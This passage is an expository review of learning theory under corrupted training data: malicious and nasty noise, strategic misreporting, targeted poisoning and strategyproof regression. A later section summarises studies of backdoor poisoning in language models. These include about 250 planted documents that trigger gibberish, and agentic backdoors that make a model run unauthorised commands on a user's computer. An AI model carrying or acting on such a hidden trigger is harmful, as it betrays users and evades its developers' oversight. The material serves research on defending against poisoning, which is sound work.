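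In distribution-free learning, if a fast algorithm can learn a class under malicious noise, then a fast algorithm can also learn it under nasty noise at the same rate. Suppose 10% of candidates score 45 and a nasty adversary deletes all their results. The remaining clean results look like a fair sample from a population in which nobody scores 45. A distribution-free learner has to work for that population too, so it can still learn after the deletions. It may be wrong about the candidates who score 45, but they are only 10% of the real population. The examples the adversary adds are no worse than malicious noise.

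A learner with error ε under malicious noise therefore has an error of about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, where η is the noise rate. At a noise rate of 10%, an error of 11.1% becomes 20%. These are the lowest errors a deterministic learner can achieve under malicious and nasty noise, respectively.

A nasty adversary also sees the whole sample before it acts. To remove this advantage, the learner collects far more examples than it needs and trains on a random subset, which the adversary cannot predict. Blanc and Valiant proved in 2025 that this works in general, but their bound on the sample size is large, growing as n⁴ when the original learner uses n examples.

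One consequence, not proved before, is that Kearns and Li's method of rerunning a noise-free learner has a counterpart for nasty noise that tolerates a noise rate of the same order, (log m)/m.

### Why testing the rules can fail

Kearns and Li's method runs a learner many times and then tests the resulting rules to pick the best one. Learning theorists routinely use this procedure to make an unreliable learner reliable. Blanc and colleagues show that this procedure can fail completely under nasty noise, because the adversary sees the test examples before corrupting the training examples.

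In the counterexample, the target either passes everyone or fails everyone. The learner can easily tell which from the majority of the labels, and it usually outputs the right rule. But with a small probability, say 5%, it outputs a rule that correctly labels only the candidates on a certain list. It reads this list from a kind of input that never occurs naturally.

The adversary plants copies of such an input, with a list of every candidate in the entire data set, including the part reserved for testing. The bad rules then make no mistakes on the test, although they are wrong about at least 99% of the population. If the learner produces 1,000 rules, about 50 are bad, and all 1,000 have perfect scores. The learner therefore picks a bad one about 5% of the time, however many rules it produces.

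The solution is to skip the test. The learner shuffles the data, splits them into k groups and learns a rule from each. It labels each new input with one of the k rules, picked at random. The error of this randomised hypothesis is the average error of the k rules, so a few bad rules raise it only a little.

The adversary sees all the groups together, so it could still try to make many of the rules bad at once, but Blanc and colleagues prove that this rarely succeeds. Suppose the average error were far too high with probability δ. In those cases, the distribution of a randomly chosen group would still be within total variation distance √(ln(1/δ)/(2k)) of an ordinary sample's, which is about 5% for k = 1,000 groups and δ = 1%. An adversary could then use the same corruptions against a single ordinary sample and push the original learner's average error above its guarantee, which is impossible.

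### Fixed distributions and contradictory examples

When the learner has to succeed for only one known distribution, nasty noise can be much harder than malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues prove this assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. For any ratio, say 100, there is then a class that a fast algorithm can learn to high accuracy at some malicious noise rate η, but that no fast algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy at a nasty noise rate of η/100.

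Each rule in the class contains a secret key. On some inputs, the labels give an encoded version of the key, with each bit repeated many times. On the others, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, which looks like coin flips to any fast algorithm without the key. The learner therefore has to recover the key from the first group of inputs.

A malicious adversary cannot choose to remove the correct labels for a bit. It can add opposite ones, but the learner can tell from the contradiction that someone has tampered with the bit, and treats it as missing. The code is designed so that a fast algorithm can narrow the key down to a short list even when many bits are missing, and the learner then checks each candidate against the second group of inputs. A nasty adversary can change the labels themselves and leave no contradiction. The encoded keys consist almost entirely of zeros, so this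 adversary only has to turn the few ones into zeros to make every key look the same. With unlimited time, a learner could try every key under either kind of noise.

This learner relies on contradictory examples as evidence of tampering. Many other algorithms are unaffected by them, so adding the same input twice, once as a pass and once as a fail, does not change their output. This is true of disagreement minimisation, because every rule gets exactly one of the two examples wrong, and of the averaging method for halfspaces, because the two examples cancel.

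For algorithms that ignore contradictions, Blanc and colleagues show that the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two. If such an algorithm is fast and tolerates a malicious noise rate of 10%, a fast algorithm can reach almost the same accuracy at any nasty noise rate below 5%. This is because a malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using two corrupted examples for each replacement. The first contradicts the example that the nasty adversary would have removed, so the algorithm ignores both, and the second is the replacement. If one-way functions exist, no general conversion can improve on the factor of two.

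Blanc and colleagues built the class with the secret keys to separate the two kinds of noise. They leave open whether ignoring contradictory examples is ever a disadvantage for a class that arises naturally.

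## Why the models give the adversary no motives

An economist would normally describe a person who corrupts data by what they gain, what they give up and how they respond to the learner's choices. The definitions of malicious and nasty noise include none of these. The adversary receives no payoff when the learned rule is wrong and gives up nothing to corrupt an example. The noise rate η is fixed, so the adversary corrupts the same share of the data whether the learner is easy or hard to mislead.

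The introduction to Kearns and Li's paper mentions an adversary "whose goal is to foil the learning algorithm", but their definition gives it no goal and lets a corrupted example be anything. Bshouty and colleagues gave the adversary more power but still no payoff. The number of examples the adversary may corrupt does not depend on the learner.

### Errors that nobody intended

Most of the errors that Kearns and Li had in mind were accidents, so there was no motive or payoff to model. A teacher training an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, might occasionally make a mistake. Communication equipment might garble examples on the way to the learner, sometimes in bursts, and computer hardware might fail.

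Kearns and Li introduced an adversary because they did not want to assume that errors have a convenient form. Valiant's model makes no assumption about the distribution of inputs, and they thought it would be inconsistent to then assume well-behaved errors. They argued that errors in a real computer may be rare but corrupt the data unpredictably when they occur. A learner that can withstand the worst possible errors can also withstand errors with accidental causes, such as a faulty cable.

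They did make an assumption about the number of errors: their algorithms receive an upper bound on η, since the exact rate is usually unknown and may change over time. They were hopeful about practical use only if someone can "reliably control the rate of error to a small amount". Maintenance can do this for a cable, but it is much less clear who controls the rate when people decide for themselves whether to lie.

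### The argument for leaving motives out

There is also a good argument for ignoring motives when the corruption is deliberate:

1. The learner usually does not know who is corrupting the data or what they want.
2. A guarantee against every way of corrupting a fraction η of the examples also covers whatever a person with particular motives would do.
3. So the learner can rely on the guarantee without knowing anyone's motives.

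The second premise is true, but it applies only to guarantees. Disagreement minimisation has an error of at most about 20% against every nasty adversary with a noise rate of 10%, including a corrupt clerk or a competitor. The impossibility results show only that some adversary can cause an error of 20%, and a real person may have no reason to do what that adversary does.

In the example behind the 2η limit, 20% of exam candidates score 45 and the pass mark is either 40 or 50. Suppose a tutoring school whose students tend to score 45 can corrupt 10% of the data and wants the learner to choose the lower mark. If the true mark is 50, the school changes half of the fails at 45 to passes. If the true mark is 40, those candidates already pass, so the school leaves the data alone. A learner that knows what the school wants can therefore treat any fail at 45 as proof that the mark is 50. The school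 cannot remove all these fails, because they make up 20% of the data and it can corrupt only 10%, so the learner makes no mistakes.

The 20% limit depends on an adversary who also turns passes into fails when the true mark is 40, which the school would never do.

### The learner's error as the adversary's payoff

The models can also be read as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, describe a related problem this way, in which an opponent alters the inputs that a trained classifier receives. For corrupted training data, the learner chooses an algorithm to achieve

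min over algorithms of (max over targets, distributions and corruptions of the error).

The adversary's payoff is the learner's error, and the bound is the lowest error the learner can guarantee in the worst case. Under nasty noise at rate η, this is about 2η for deterministic rules. The worst case also includes the target and distribution hardest for the learner, although a real corrupter cannot choose either.

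Ehrenberg and colleagues represent an opponent's motives by a utility function u(y, ŷ), the opponent's gain when an input with true label y receives the prediction ŷ. They show that defending against the worst possible utility function is the same as defending against an opponent who gains equally from every mistake. This is the argument's second premise in game-theoretic terms: nobody can cause more mistakes than someone who is trying to cause as many as possible.

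The game also implicitly lets the adversary corrupt examples freely up to the noise rate and not at all beyond it. Real adversaries rarely face such a limit, and when corrupting each example takes money or effort, the noise rate depends on the learner.

Suppose a company earns €1,000 for each percentage point of error it causes, and corrupting x% of the data costs it €100 × x², because each further example is harder to reach. If each point of corruption adds two points of error, the company's profit is 2,000x − 100x², which is highest at x = 10, where the error is 20%. If a better learner limits the damage to one point of error per point of corruption, the profit is 1,000x − 100x², which is highest at x = 5, where the error is 5%. The better learner cuts the error to a quarter because it also makes corruption less profitable, so the company corrupts less data. If the noise rate were fixed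 at 10%, the error would only halve.

A company might instead corrupt more data in the second case. If it needs exactly ten points of error to achieve its aim, it would corrupt 5% of the data in the first case and 10% in the second.

### Evidence that misreporting depends on the rule

*Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) discusses the fashion chain Zara, which predicted each shop's demand partly from its manager's requests. Managers frequently asked for more than they needed, apparently most often when they expected the warehouse to run short. The amount of false data therefore depended on what the managers stood to gain.

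Changing the rule that combines the reports may also change how people report. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, studied 29,383 scores that judges gave in freeski halfpipe, an Olympic event in which skiers perform tricks. Until the 2018/19 season, a skier's result was the average of five judges' scores out of 100. The organisers then used panels of at least six judges and dropped the highest and lowest scores.

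Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.365 points more than the other judges did for the same run. Afterwards the difference was 0.125 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Krumer and colleagues calculate that the larger panels could explain at most a 20% reduction, but the difference fell by 66%.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The overall drop is not statistically significant. The bias fell sharply in men's finals, from 0.635 to 0.105 points, but hardly changed in women's finals. From 2019/20, officials also had an automatic alert for large gaps between judges' scores, which alone could have discouraged favouritism.

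Theory suggests that dropping a few extreme scores would not make people honest if they care only about the result. *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019) analyses groups whose members each want the result to be as close as possible to their own preferred value. Suppose five people prefer 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85, and the rule averages the middle three reports. If everyone is honest, the result is 35. The person who prefers 25 can lower the result to about 28 by reporting 0. The others can exaggerate too, and in equilibrium the reports are 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100, with a result of about 33.

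With honest reports the median is 25, and the person who prefers 65 cannot raise it by reporting 100. Nobody can bring the median closer to their preferred value by lying, whatever the others report.

Two rules can be almost equally robust to an adversary but lead to very different amounts of lying. Given 101 reports, one rule drops the 49 highest and 49 lowest and averages the other three, while a second takes the median. The first result stays within the range of the honest reports as long as at most 49 are false, and the second as long as at most 50 are. But Louis and colleagues prove that under any trimming short of the median, everyone who prefers a lower result reports the minimum and everyone who prefers a higher one reports the maximum. This holds in every equilibrium in which no group can gain by changing its reports together. Under the median, no one can gain by lying, whatever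 the others report.

Louis and colleagues tested this with 135 students in groups of five. Most reports were at an extreme when the rule was the mean or dropped only one report from each end, but not when it was the median. The skiing judges seem to have responded more to mild trimming than this theory predicts. One possible reason is reputation, because the published results show which scores the organisers dropped.

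Even the median does not make everyone honest. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) asked groups of five to divide a budget among three projects. They compared the mean with an adjusted median, under which honesty is usually, but not always, a best choice. More people voted honestly under the median, but many others chose a lie that served them equally well. If the median is 25, a person who prefers 65 gets the same result by reporting 65 or 100, so lying increases the noise rate without doing any damage.

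### When everyone might misreport

For deterministic rules, the error limits under malicious and nasty noise reach 50%, which is no better than guessing, well before half of the data are false. If every source has a reason to lie, the only safe value for η is 100%.

However, many lies may cause only a small error. If the five people who prefer 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 use the ordinary average, honest reports give 39. In equilibrium they again report 0, 0, 0, 100 and 100. All five reports are false, but the average rises by only one point, to 40.

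With the right rule, there may be no reason to lie. Suppose 100 people have seen a film, and a website will publish a single verdict, "recommended" or "not recommended". Each person wants the verdict to match their own opinion. The website publishes the majority view, or "not recommended" if there is a tie. If someone who liked the film votes against it, they can only make "recommended" less likely, so an honest vote is their best choice whatever the other 99 do. A group cannot gain by lying together either, because those who want a different verdict are already voting for it.

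None of the 100 voters has anything to gain by lying, but an analysis that ignores motives has to allow for all of them lying or assume a limit on the number of liars. Even a low limit would be a problem in a close vote. If 55 people liked the film and 45 did not, an adversary could create a tie by changing five votes and reverse the verdict by changing six.

The incentives do not rule out a bad result. If all 100 people voted "not recommended", no single person could change the verdict by switching to an honest vote. Majority voting ensures only that nobody gains by lying, so people could still lie when their vote makes no difference.

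The goal has also changed. In PAC learning there is one true rule, and a learner that disagreed with it 45% of the time would have learned almost nothing. The verdict "recommended" disagrees with 45 of the 100 people, but no verdict would satisfy more of them, and there is no true verdict to recover. Dekel and colleagues define this goal for regression, where the learner predicts numbers. Source i believes that the correct value for input x is oᵢ(x), and cares about some inputs more than others, as described by a distribution ρᵢ. The learner looks for the function f with the lowest average loss over all n sources:

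(1/n) × Σᵢ E[loss(f(x), oᵢ(x))], with x drawn from ρᵢ.

Even if the question had a true answer, such as whether the film was shot in Norway, honest voters could be wrong. Good incentives can prevent deliberate lies, but the learner would still have to tolerate honest mistakes.

Dekel and colleagues contrast tolerating noise with discouraging people from adding it. They show that when each source cares about a single input, minimising the total absolute error on the reports leaves no group of sources with a reason to lie. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, place "strategic noise" between random and adversarial noise. They consider the adversarial approach "often too pessimistic" and say that the right incentives could give a learner uncontaminated data if the assumptions about the sources are correct.

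"Middle ground" describes strategic sources' intentions better than their number, because they are less hostile than an adversary but there may be more of them. *The Effect of Strategic Noise in Linear Regression* (Hossain and Shah, 2020) allows any number of sources to be strategic, from one to all of them, and the learner does not know which.

Hossain and Shah also show that even one strategic source can do a lot of damage by some measures. Suppose 99 sources have a true value of 100, one has a true value of 99, and the learner publishes the average. The last source can report 0, which lowers the average from 99.99 to 99. This is a drop of only about one point, but it raises the sum of squared errors over all the sources from about 1 to 99. In general, they prove that this sum can rise by a factor proportional to the number of sources.

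### When the source and the learner partly agree

Worst-case models also leave out any interests that the source and the learner share. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) studies a source who holds all the data and can report anything, and a learner who knows how their interests differ. The learner uses the source's motives to work out what the report reveals, rather than training on it directly as in models of data poisoning.

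Suppose the learner has to choose a number between 0 and 100. The source knows the correct number but wants the learner to choose one that is 10 higher. If the learner believed reports that gave an exact number, the source would add 10 to each. If the learner subtracted 10, the source would add 20, and so on.

A vaguer report can be credible. Suppose the source says only whether the correct number is below or above 30. If all numbers are equally likely beforehand, the learner's best choices are 15 and 65, the middle of each range. A source who knows that the number is exactly 30 wants the learner to choose 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so they are indifferent between the two reports. They prefer 15 if the number is lower and 65 if it is higher, so they have no reason to lie. The learner's typical error (root mean square) falls from 29 points without a report to 18 with one.

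If the bias is b points, the dividing line is at 50 − 2b, which is above zero only if b is less than 25. Aryal and colleagues prove that no informative report is credible in this example if the bias is larger. When the learner has to choose several numbers, the source may be able to reveal something however large the bias is. For example, someone who wants a university to give more weight to exam marks may have no reason to lie about how useful interviews are. Aryal and colleagues prove that the source can reveal something when the learner's initial uncertainty is the same in every direction.

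A learner that prepared for every possible corruption would have to ignore this source, because any report could be false. But using the reports requires knowing the bias. If the learner assumed a bias of ten points but the source actually wanted the number to be 40 points higher, the source would always say "above 30" and the learner would always choose 65. Its typical error would be 33 points, worse than if it ignored the source.

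### When the learner is wrong about the motives

This risk is the main reply to critics of worst-case models. Ehrenberg and colleagues concede that it applies to their own approach, in which the learner lists the motives it considers plausible and prepares for the worst of them. A short list allows better accuracy but may leave out the adversary's real motive. In their experiments, classifiers trained against the wrong motive were less protected than those trained against an unrestricted adversary. A longer list reduces this risk, but listing every possible motive brings back the worst-case model.

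Knowing people's motives may not be enough to predict what they do. Louis and colleagues set participants' motives by paying them more when the result was closer to their assigned value. Under the two averaging rules, the results still lay between the equilibrium and the honest outcome, with weights of about 77% and 23%.

Worst-case guarantees also depend on an assumed noise rate, but a small mistake about it does limited damage. If the nasty noise rate is 12% instead of 10%, the error bound for disagreement minimisation rises from about 20% to 24%. A mistake about motives can do much more damage. The learner that treated any fail at 45 as proof of the higher pass mark made no errors as long as only the tutoring school tampered with the data. If the true mark is 40 and a rival school changes a single pass at 45 to a fail, the learner chooses 50 and misclassifies 20% of candidates.

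## Attackers who want one particular mistake

A worst-case guarantee covers adversaries with any motive, but it limits only the total number of mistakes, not which inputs they affect. An email filter with a 1% error rate makes 10,000 mistakes per million emails. If one company's invoices make up 0.1% of all email, the filter could block every one of them, which would account for only 1,000 of those mistakes.

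A competitor could cause this by corrupting very few examples. A training set of a million emails would contain about 1,000 of the company's invoices, all labelled as legitimate. If the competitor can choose which examples to corrupt, and the filter can treat these invoices as a separate category, relabelling just over 500 of them as spam is enough, which is a nasty noise rate η of about 0.05%. The filter then marks all the company's invoices as spam, as the competitor wanted, but its overall error is 0.1%, which is within the 2η that disagreement minimisation guarantees.

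### When the adversary knows the test input

Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, study adversaries who have a single input in mind, such as a loan applicant who wants the bank to approve his own application. Their model works as follows:

1. Chance draws n examples and one test input from the same distribution. Some rule in the class labels all of them correctly.
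2. The adversary sees the examples and the test input, and replaces up to ηn of the examples with anything.
3. The learner, who does not know the test input, learns a rule from the corrupted data.
4. The adversary wins if the rule mislabels the test input.

The error is now the probability that the adversary can make the learner misclassify a randomly drawn test input. The adversary can prepare a different corrupted data set for each test input, whereas under nasty noise it must use the same one for all of them.

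Hanneke and colleagues prove that the lowest error a learner can guarantee against a targeted attack is proportional to ηd, where d is the VC dimension. Without targeting, the lowest error it can guarantee is 2η, regardless of d.

A forest with 101 species of mushroom shows where the factor d comes from. The learner must work out which species are edible, and knowing about one does not help with another, so d is 101. One species makes up 95% of the mushrooms, and the other 100 make up 0.05% each. The learner has 100,000 labelled mushrooms, including about 50 of each rare species. The adversary can corrupt 100 of the 100,000, a noise rate of 0.1%.

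An untargeted adversary has to divide the 100 corruptions among the species. Relabelling half of a rare species' examples makes its labels useless and takes about 25 corruptions, so the adversary can do this to four species. Together they make up 0.2% of the forest, or 2η.

A targeted adversary first sees which species the test mushroom belongs to. If the species is rare, 100 corruptions are more than enough to relabel all 50 or so of its examples. A learner that follows the labels is then wrong about every rare mushroom, an error of 5%. A learner that ignores the labels and guesses is wrong about half the rare mushrooms, an error of 2.5%, and no learner can do better. Each additional rare species adds to the error because the adversary can use the whole budget against that species when the test mushroom belongs to it. For pass marks, where d is 1, an adversary that knows the test input can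 increase the error by at most a constant factor.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The learner that achieves error proportional to ηd divides the examples into about 7ηn groups, learns a rule from each group, and labels each new input by majority vote. Each corrupted example belongs to only one group, so the adversary can affect only about one group in seven. If fewer than a sixth of the rules would have been wrong about an input without corruption, fewer than a third are wrong after corruption, so the vote is still correct.

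Each group has about 1/(7η) examples, however large the whole sample is. With that many clean examples, a good learner has an average error of at most 7ηd. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a sixth or more of the rules are wrong about a random input is at most six times that error, or 42ηd.

When learning a pass mark from a million examples at a noise rate of 0.01%, the learner forms 700 groups of about 1,430 examples each, and its error is at most 0.42%. For richer classes the bound is often too high to be useful, and in the mushroom example it is over 400%. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and their upper bound is more than 1,300 times their lower bound of ηd/32 (or 1%, if that is smaller).

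The vote also shows how secure each prediction is. If 600 of the 700 rules pass a candidate and 100 fail them, 249 corrupted examples could not have changed the result. This guarantees only that the prediction is stable, and a stable prediction can still be wrong. For example, a learner that predicts that every candidate will fail, regardless of the data, is perfectly stable but often wrong.

### When no rule is perfect

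Targeting does much more damage if even the best rule in the class makes mistakes. Suppose 10,000 candidates have the same score and each has a 50% chance of passing, so any prediction is wrong half of the time. The number of passes almost always lies between 4,850 and 5,150. If the learner predicts the more common result, an adversary who knows that the next candidate will pass can make fails the majority by changing at most about 150 results. A noise rate of 1.5% is therefore enough to make the learner wrong almost every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that for every deterministic learner there are cases like this, in which a little corruption raises its error to roughly twice the lowest possible error.

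*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that randomised learners avoid this. For example, the learner could predict a pass with a probability that rises steadily from 0% to 100% as the share of passes in the data rises from 40% to 60%. Changing 1.5% of the results then moves the probability by only 7.5 percentage points, so the error rises from 50% to about 57.5%.

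A more gradual rise would make the learner harder to manipulate but less accurate on clean data. The best compromise adds an error of about √η. With d unrelated inputs, the adversary can concentrate on the 1/d of the data that matters, so the effective noise rate is dη and the added error is about √(dη). Chornomaz and colleagues prove that this error is optimal up to logarithmic factors, and that a learner can achieve it even if the adversary sees the learner's coin flips in advance.

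### Predictions that come with a guarantee

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that certifies that its predictions are correct as well as stable. It outputs a level of corruption with each prediction. The prediction is correct if the target function is in the class and the adversary has corrupted no more than that share of the examples, even if the whole attack was aimed at that input.

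For each new input, the learner looks at the rules that pass it and finds the fewest examples any of them contradicts. It does the same for the rules that fail it, then predicts the label with the lower number. If every rule that gives the other label contradicts at least k examples, that label can be right only if the adversary corrupted at least k examples, so the prediction withstands k − 1 corruptions. The learner can run each search with an ordinary disagreement minimiser by adding enough copies of the new input, with that search's label, to the data.

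With fails at 8, 17, 23, 36 and 44 and passes at 53, 61, 72, 85 and 94, the learner would give these answers:

| New score | Prediction | Results that contradict the other label | Corruptions withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Pass | 53, 61, 72, 85 | 3 of 10 |
| 70 | Pass | 53, 61 | 1 of 10 |
| 58 | Pass | 53 | 0 |
| 50 | None | None | No guarantee |

An adversary who stays within the stated level cannot cause a wrong prediction, but can weaken the guarantees or make the learner abstain. Balcan and colleagues identified exactly which inputs are safe from this. At noise rate η, an input keeps its guarantee if every rule that differs from the target on at most a fraction 2η of the clean examples gives it the same label. If one of those rules labels the input differently, the adversary can relabel examples to make that rule indistinguishable from the target, as in the proof of the 2η limit.

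If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the pass mark is 50 and the noise rate is 1%, only the 4% of candidates who score between 48 and 52 lose the guarantee. For halfspaces with nine features and inputs spread evenly over a ball, Balcan and colleagues calculate that over 80% of inputs keep it. With 100 features, the same formula gives only about 34%.

The guarantee disappears for very flexible classes. Blum and Saless (2024), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, point out that the learner must abstain whenever two rules fit all the data but disagree about the new input. If a class can fit any labels, this happens for every input not in the data. Blum and Saless propose a modified definition that uses regularisation (a preference for simpler rules) and still allows useful guarantees.

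### Poisoning language models with 250 documents

Large language models are very flexible, and they learn from web pages that almost anyone can write. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents an attacker would need to plant. The team, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tried to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. The model was meant to respond to the trigger with gibberish.

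They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much data. Running each combination three times produced 72 models.

With 100 documents the attack failed at every size, and with 250 it succeeded at every size. The models still wrote normally when the trigger was absent. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is a tiny share of the data:

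| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, this is one token in about 620,000. If the attack had needed the same share of the data as in the smallest model, it would have taken more than 5,000 documents.

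In fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found that varying the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs with a different behaviour, although near the threshold the outcome depended on chance differences between runs.

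### Why this is consistent with Kearns and Li

At a malicious noise rate of 0.00016%, the Kearns–Li limit η/(1 − η) is only 1.6 mistakes per million inputs. But this is an average over ordinary inputs, which almost never contain the trigger, so a model that misbehaves every time it sees the trigger can have practically the same average error as one that never does. The trigger's rarity does not protect users, because an attacker can add it to an input later.

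The theory may also explain why the size of the training set made so little difference. In Kearns and Li's proof, the adversary has to supply as many wrong examples of the disputed input as there are correct ones, and the number of correct ones grows with the sample. If the clean data never contain the trigger, the adversary has no correct examples to match, and adding more clean text does not create any.

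This does not explain why the attack took 250 documents instead of five. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. The comparison is also only an analogy, since the bounds are about yes-or-no labels, not text generation.

Average harm does depend on the share of training data that is corrupted. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a chosen fraction of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage grew approximately as a power of the corrupted fraction.

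### Harder behaviours and other obstacles

Anthropic cautioned that the 2025 result might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more demanding backdoor, which had to make a model run an unauthorised command on a user's computer and survive several stages of further training on clean data. With 250 documents, the attack never worked in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters.

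The attack did work when 0.1% of the training data, roughly 500,000 documents, was poisoned. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a standard test of ability would not have exposed them.

These experiments do not show whether the number or the share matters for this behaviour. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 21% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the largest model at the 0.1% rate gave success rates from 4% to 20%.

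An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only about 0.13% of attempts to plant text on web pages would get it into the training data after collection and filtering. At that rate, getting 250 documents in would take about 190,000 attempts.

Graf and colleagues also trained models, without any trigger, on text that favoured one company over another. Further training on clean data left about 40% of the effect in the smallest model but less than 15% in the larger ones. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size, so neither result is a safe basis for predictions about much larger models.

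Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must commit to their documents before defenders inspect the data and the trained model. In the formal models, the learner commits first, and the adversary knows the learning algorithm before corrupting any examples.

Training a separate model on each part of the data and taking a vote would give a guarantee even then, but it would require many models, each trained on little data. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, and the guarantee would cover only the outputs on which almost all of them agreed. If the developer divided 260 billion tokens among them, each model would learn from about half a billion, less than a tenth of what any model in the 2025 pretraining experiments received.

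## Sources who misreport labels to sway the result

Unlike someone who plants a backdoor to make the model misbehave, many people who supply false data only want a result that suits them. A learner can sometimes choose a rule under which lying does not help them.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share a workshop and want it to open for 2, 4 and 9 hours a week respectively. If the organiser averages their requests and everyone is honest, the result is 5 hours. Cleo can get her 9 hours by asking for 21 if the others stay honest. If the organiser takes the median instead, the result is 4, and Cleo cannot raise it. Any request above 4 leaves Ben's in the middle, and any request below 4 lowers the result.

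A rule is strategyproof if no source can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is group strategyproof if any joint lie that helps one member of a coalition hurts another. The median has both properties. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Moulin that describes every strategyproof rule for combining single numbers and treating all sources alike. Each of these rules puts some fixed numbers into the list of reports and takes the median. For example, an organiser who thinks 6 hours is reasonable could include two 6s with the three requests, and the result would be 6.

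The inputs in these models are public, and sources can misreport only their labels. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) treats the case where people change their inputs as a separate problem.

### One report from each source

A delivery company wants a formula that sets each courier's load based on vehicle size. Each courier knows how many parcels they can handle and wants a load as close to that number as possible, since a smaller load pays less and a larger one is too much work. The company asks the couriers for these numbers and fits a line to the answers.

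Dekel and colleagues' result on absolute error implies that no group of couriers has a reason to lie if the company minimises the sum of |f(xᵢ) − yᵢ| over all couriers. The company must break ties in a fixed way, and the class of functions must be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of any two of its members, as the class of straight lines does. When f has to be a constant, this method picks the median of the yᵢ.

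The proof supposes that some couriers lie, that their lies change the fitted function from f to g, and that none of them ends up with a worse load. It then derives a contradiction:

1. Replace each false report with the load that g gives that courier. The company would still choose g.
2. Move f a small step towards g. For each liar, this brings the load closer to the true number and to the false report by the same amount, or leaves it unchanged.
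3. The step therefore changes the total error by the same amount on the honest reports as on the false ones. It cannot reduce the error on the honest reports, because f was the best fit there, so it cannot reduce the error on the false reports either.
4. Total absolute error is convex, so if a small step towards g does not help, going all the way to g does not help. The two functions are at best tied on the false reports, and the tie-break that favoured f before favours it again.

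So a lie that changes the result leaves at least one of the liars worse off, whatever the other couriers report.

Squared error gives sources a reason to exaggerate, because a report pulls harder on the fit the further away it is. Dekel and colleagues show that this happens with any convex loss that eventually grows faster than every linear function. Any source whose prediction is not exactly right can then improve it by lying, as long as some function in the class would give that source the right value.

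When the loss grows more slowly than distance, a person can gain from the opposite lie. Suppose four people want 1, 2, 4 and 6, and the learner picks the constant that minimises the sum of the square roots of the errors. With honest reports it picks 2. If the person who wants 6 reports 4, the learner picks 4, because two of the reports are now 4.

### Several labels from each source

Minimizing absolute error is no longer strategyproof when a source controls several examples. Suppose the learner must choose one constant, one source has the values 1, 1 and 0, and another has 0, 0 and 1. The constants 0 and 1 have the same total error, and Dekel and colleagues' tie-break chooses 0. If the first source reports 1, 1 and 1, the learner chooses 1, which cuts that source's average error on its true values from 2/3 to 1/3.

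Dekel and colleagues remove the sources' reason to exaggerate by having the learner do it for them. Their "project-and-fit" method replaces each of a source's values with the median of that source's values, which is the constant that suits the source best, and then takes the median of all the replaced values. No group of sources can gain by lying, but the total error can be up to three times the minimum.

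The factor of three comes from taking a median twice. At least half of the replaced values are at or below the result. Each of these is the median of its source's true values, so at least half of those sources' true values are also at or below the result. This means at least a quarter of all true values are at or below the result, and by the same argument at least a quarter are at or above it. In the worst case, moving the result would bring it closer to three quarters of the true values and further from the other quarter. Dekel and colleagues also prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a factor below three, even with two sources.

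The method also works for lines through the origin, but not for lines with both a slope and an intercept. Suppose one source has the points (0, 0) and (4, 1) and the other has (1, 1) and (2, 0). The fitted line is x/4, which gives the second source an average error of 0.625. If that source reports 1 for both points, the fit becomes a flat line at 1 and its average error falls to 0.5. Dekel and colleagues conjecture that for linear functions of two or more inputs, with at least three labels per source, the only strategyproof rule that can output every function in the class is a dictatorship, which always follows the same source. A dictatorship's error can be arbitrarily many times the minimum.

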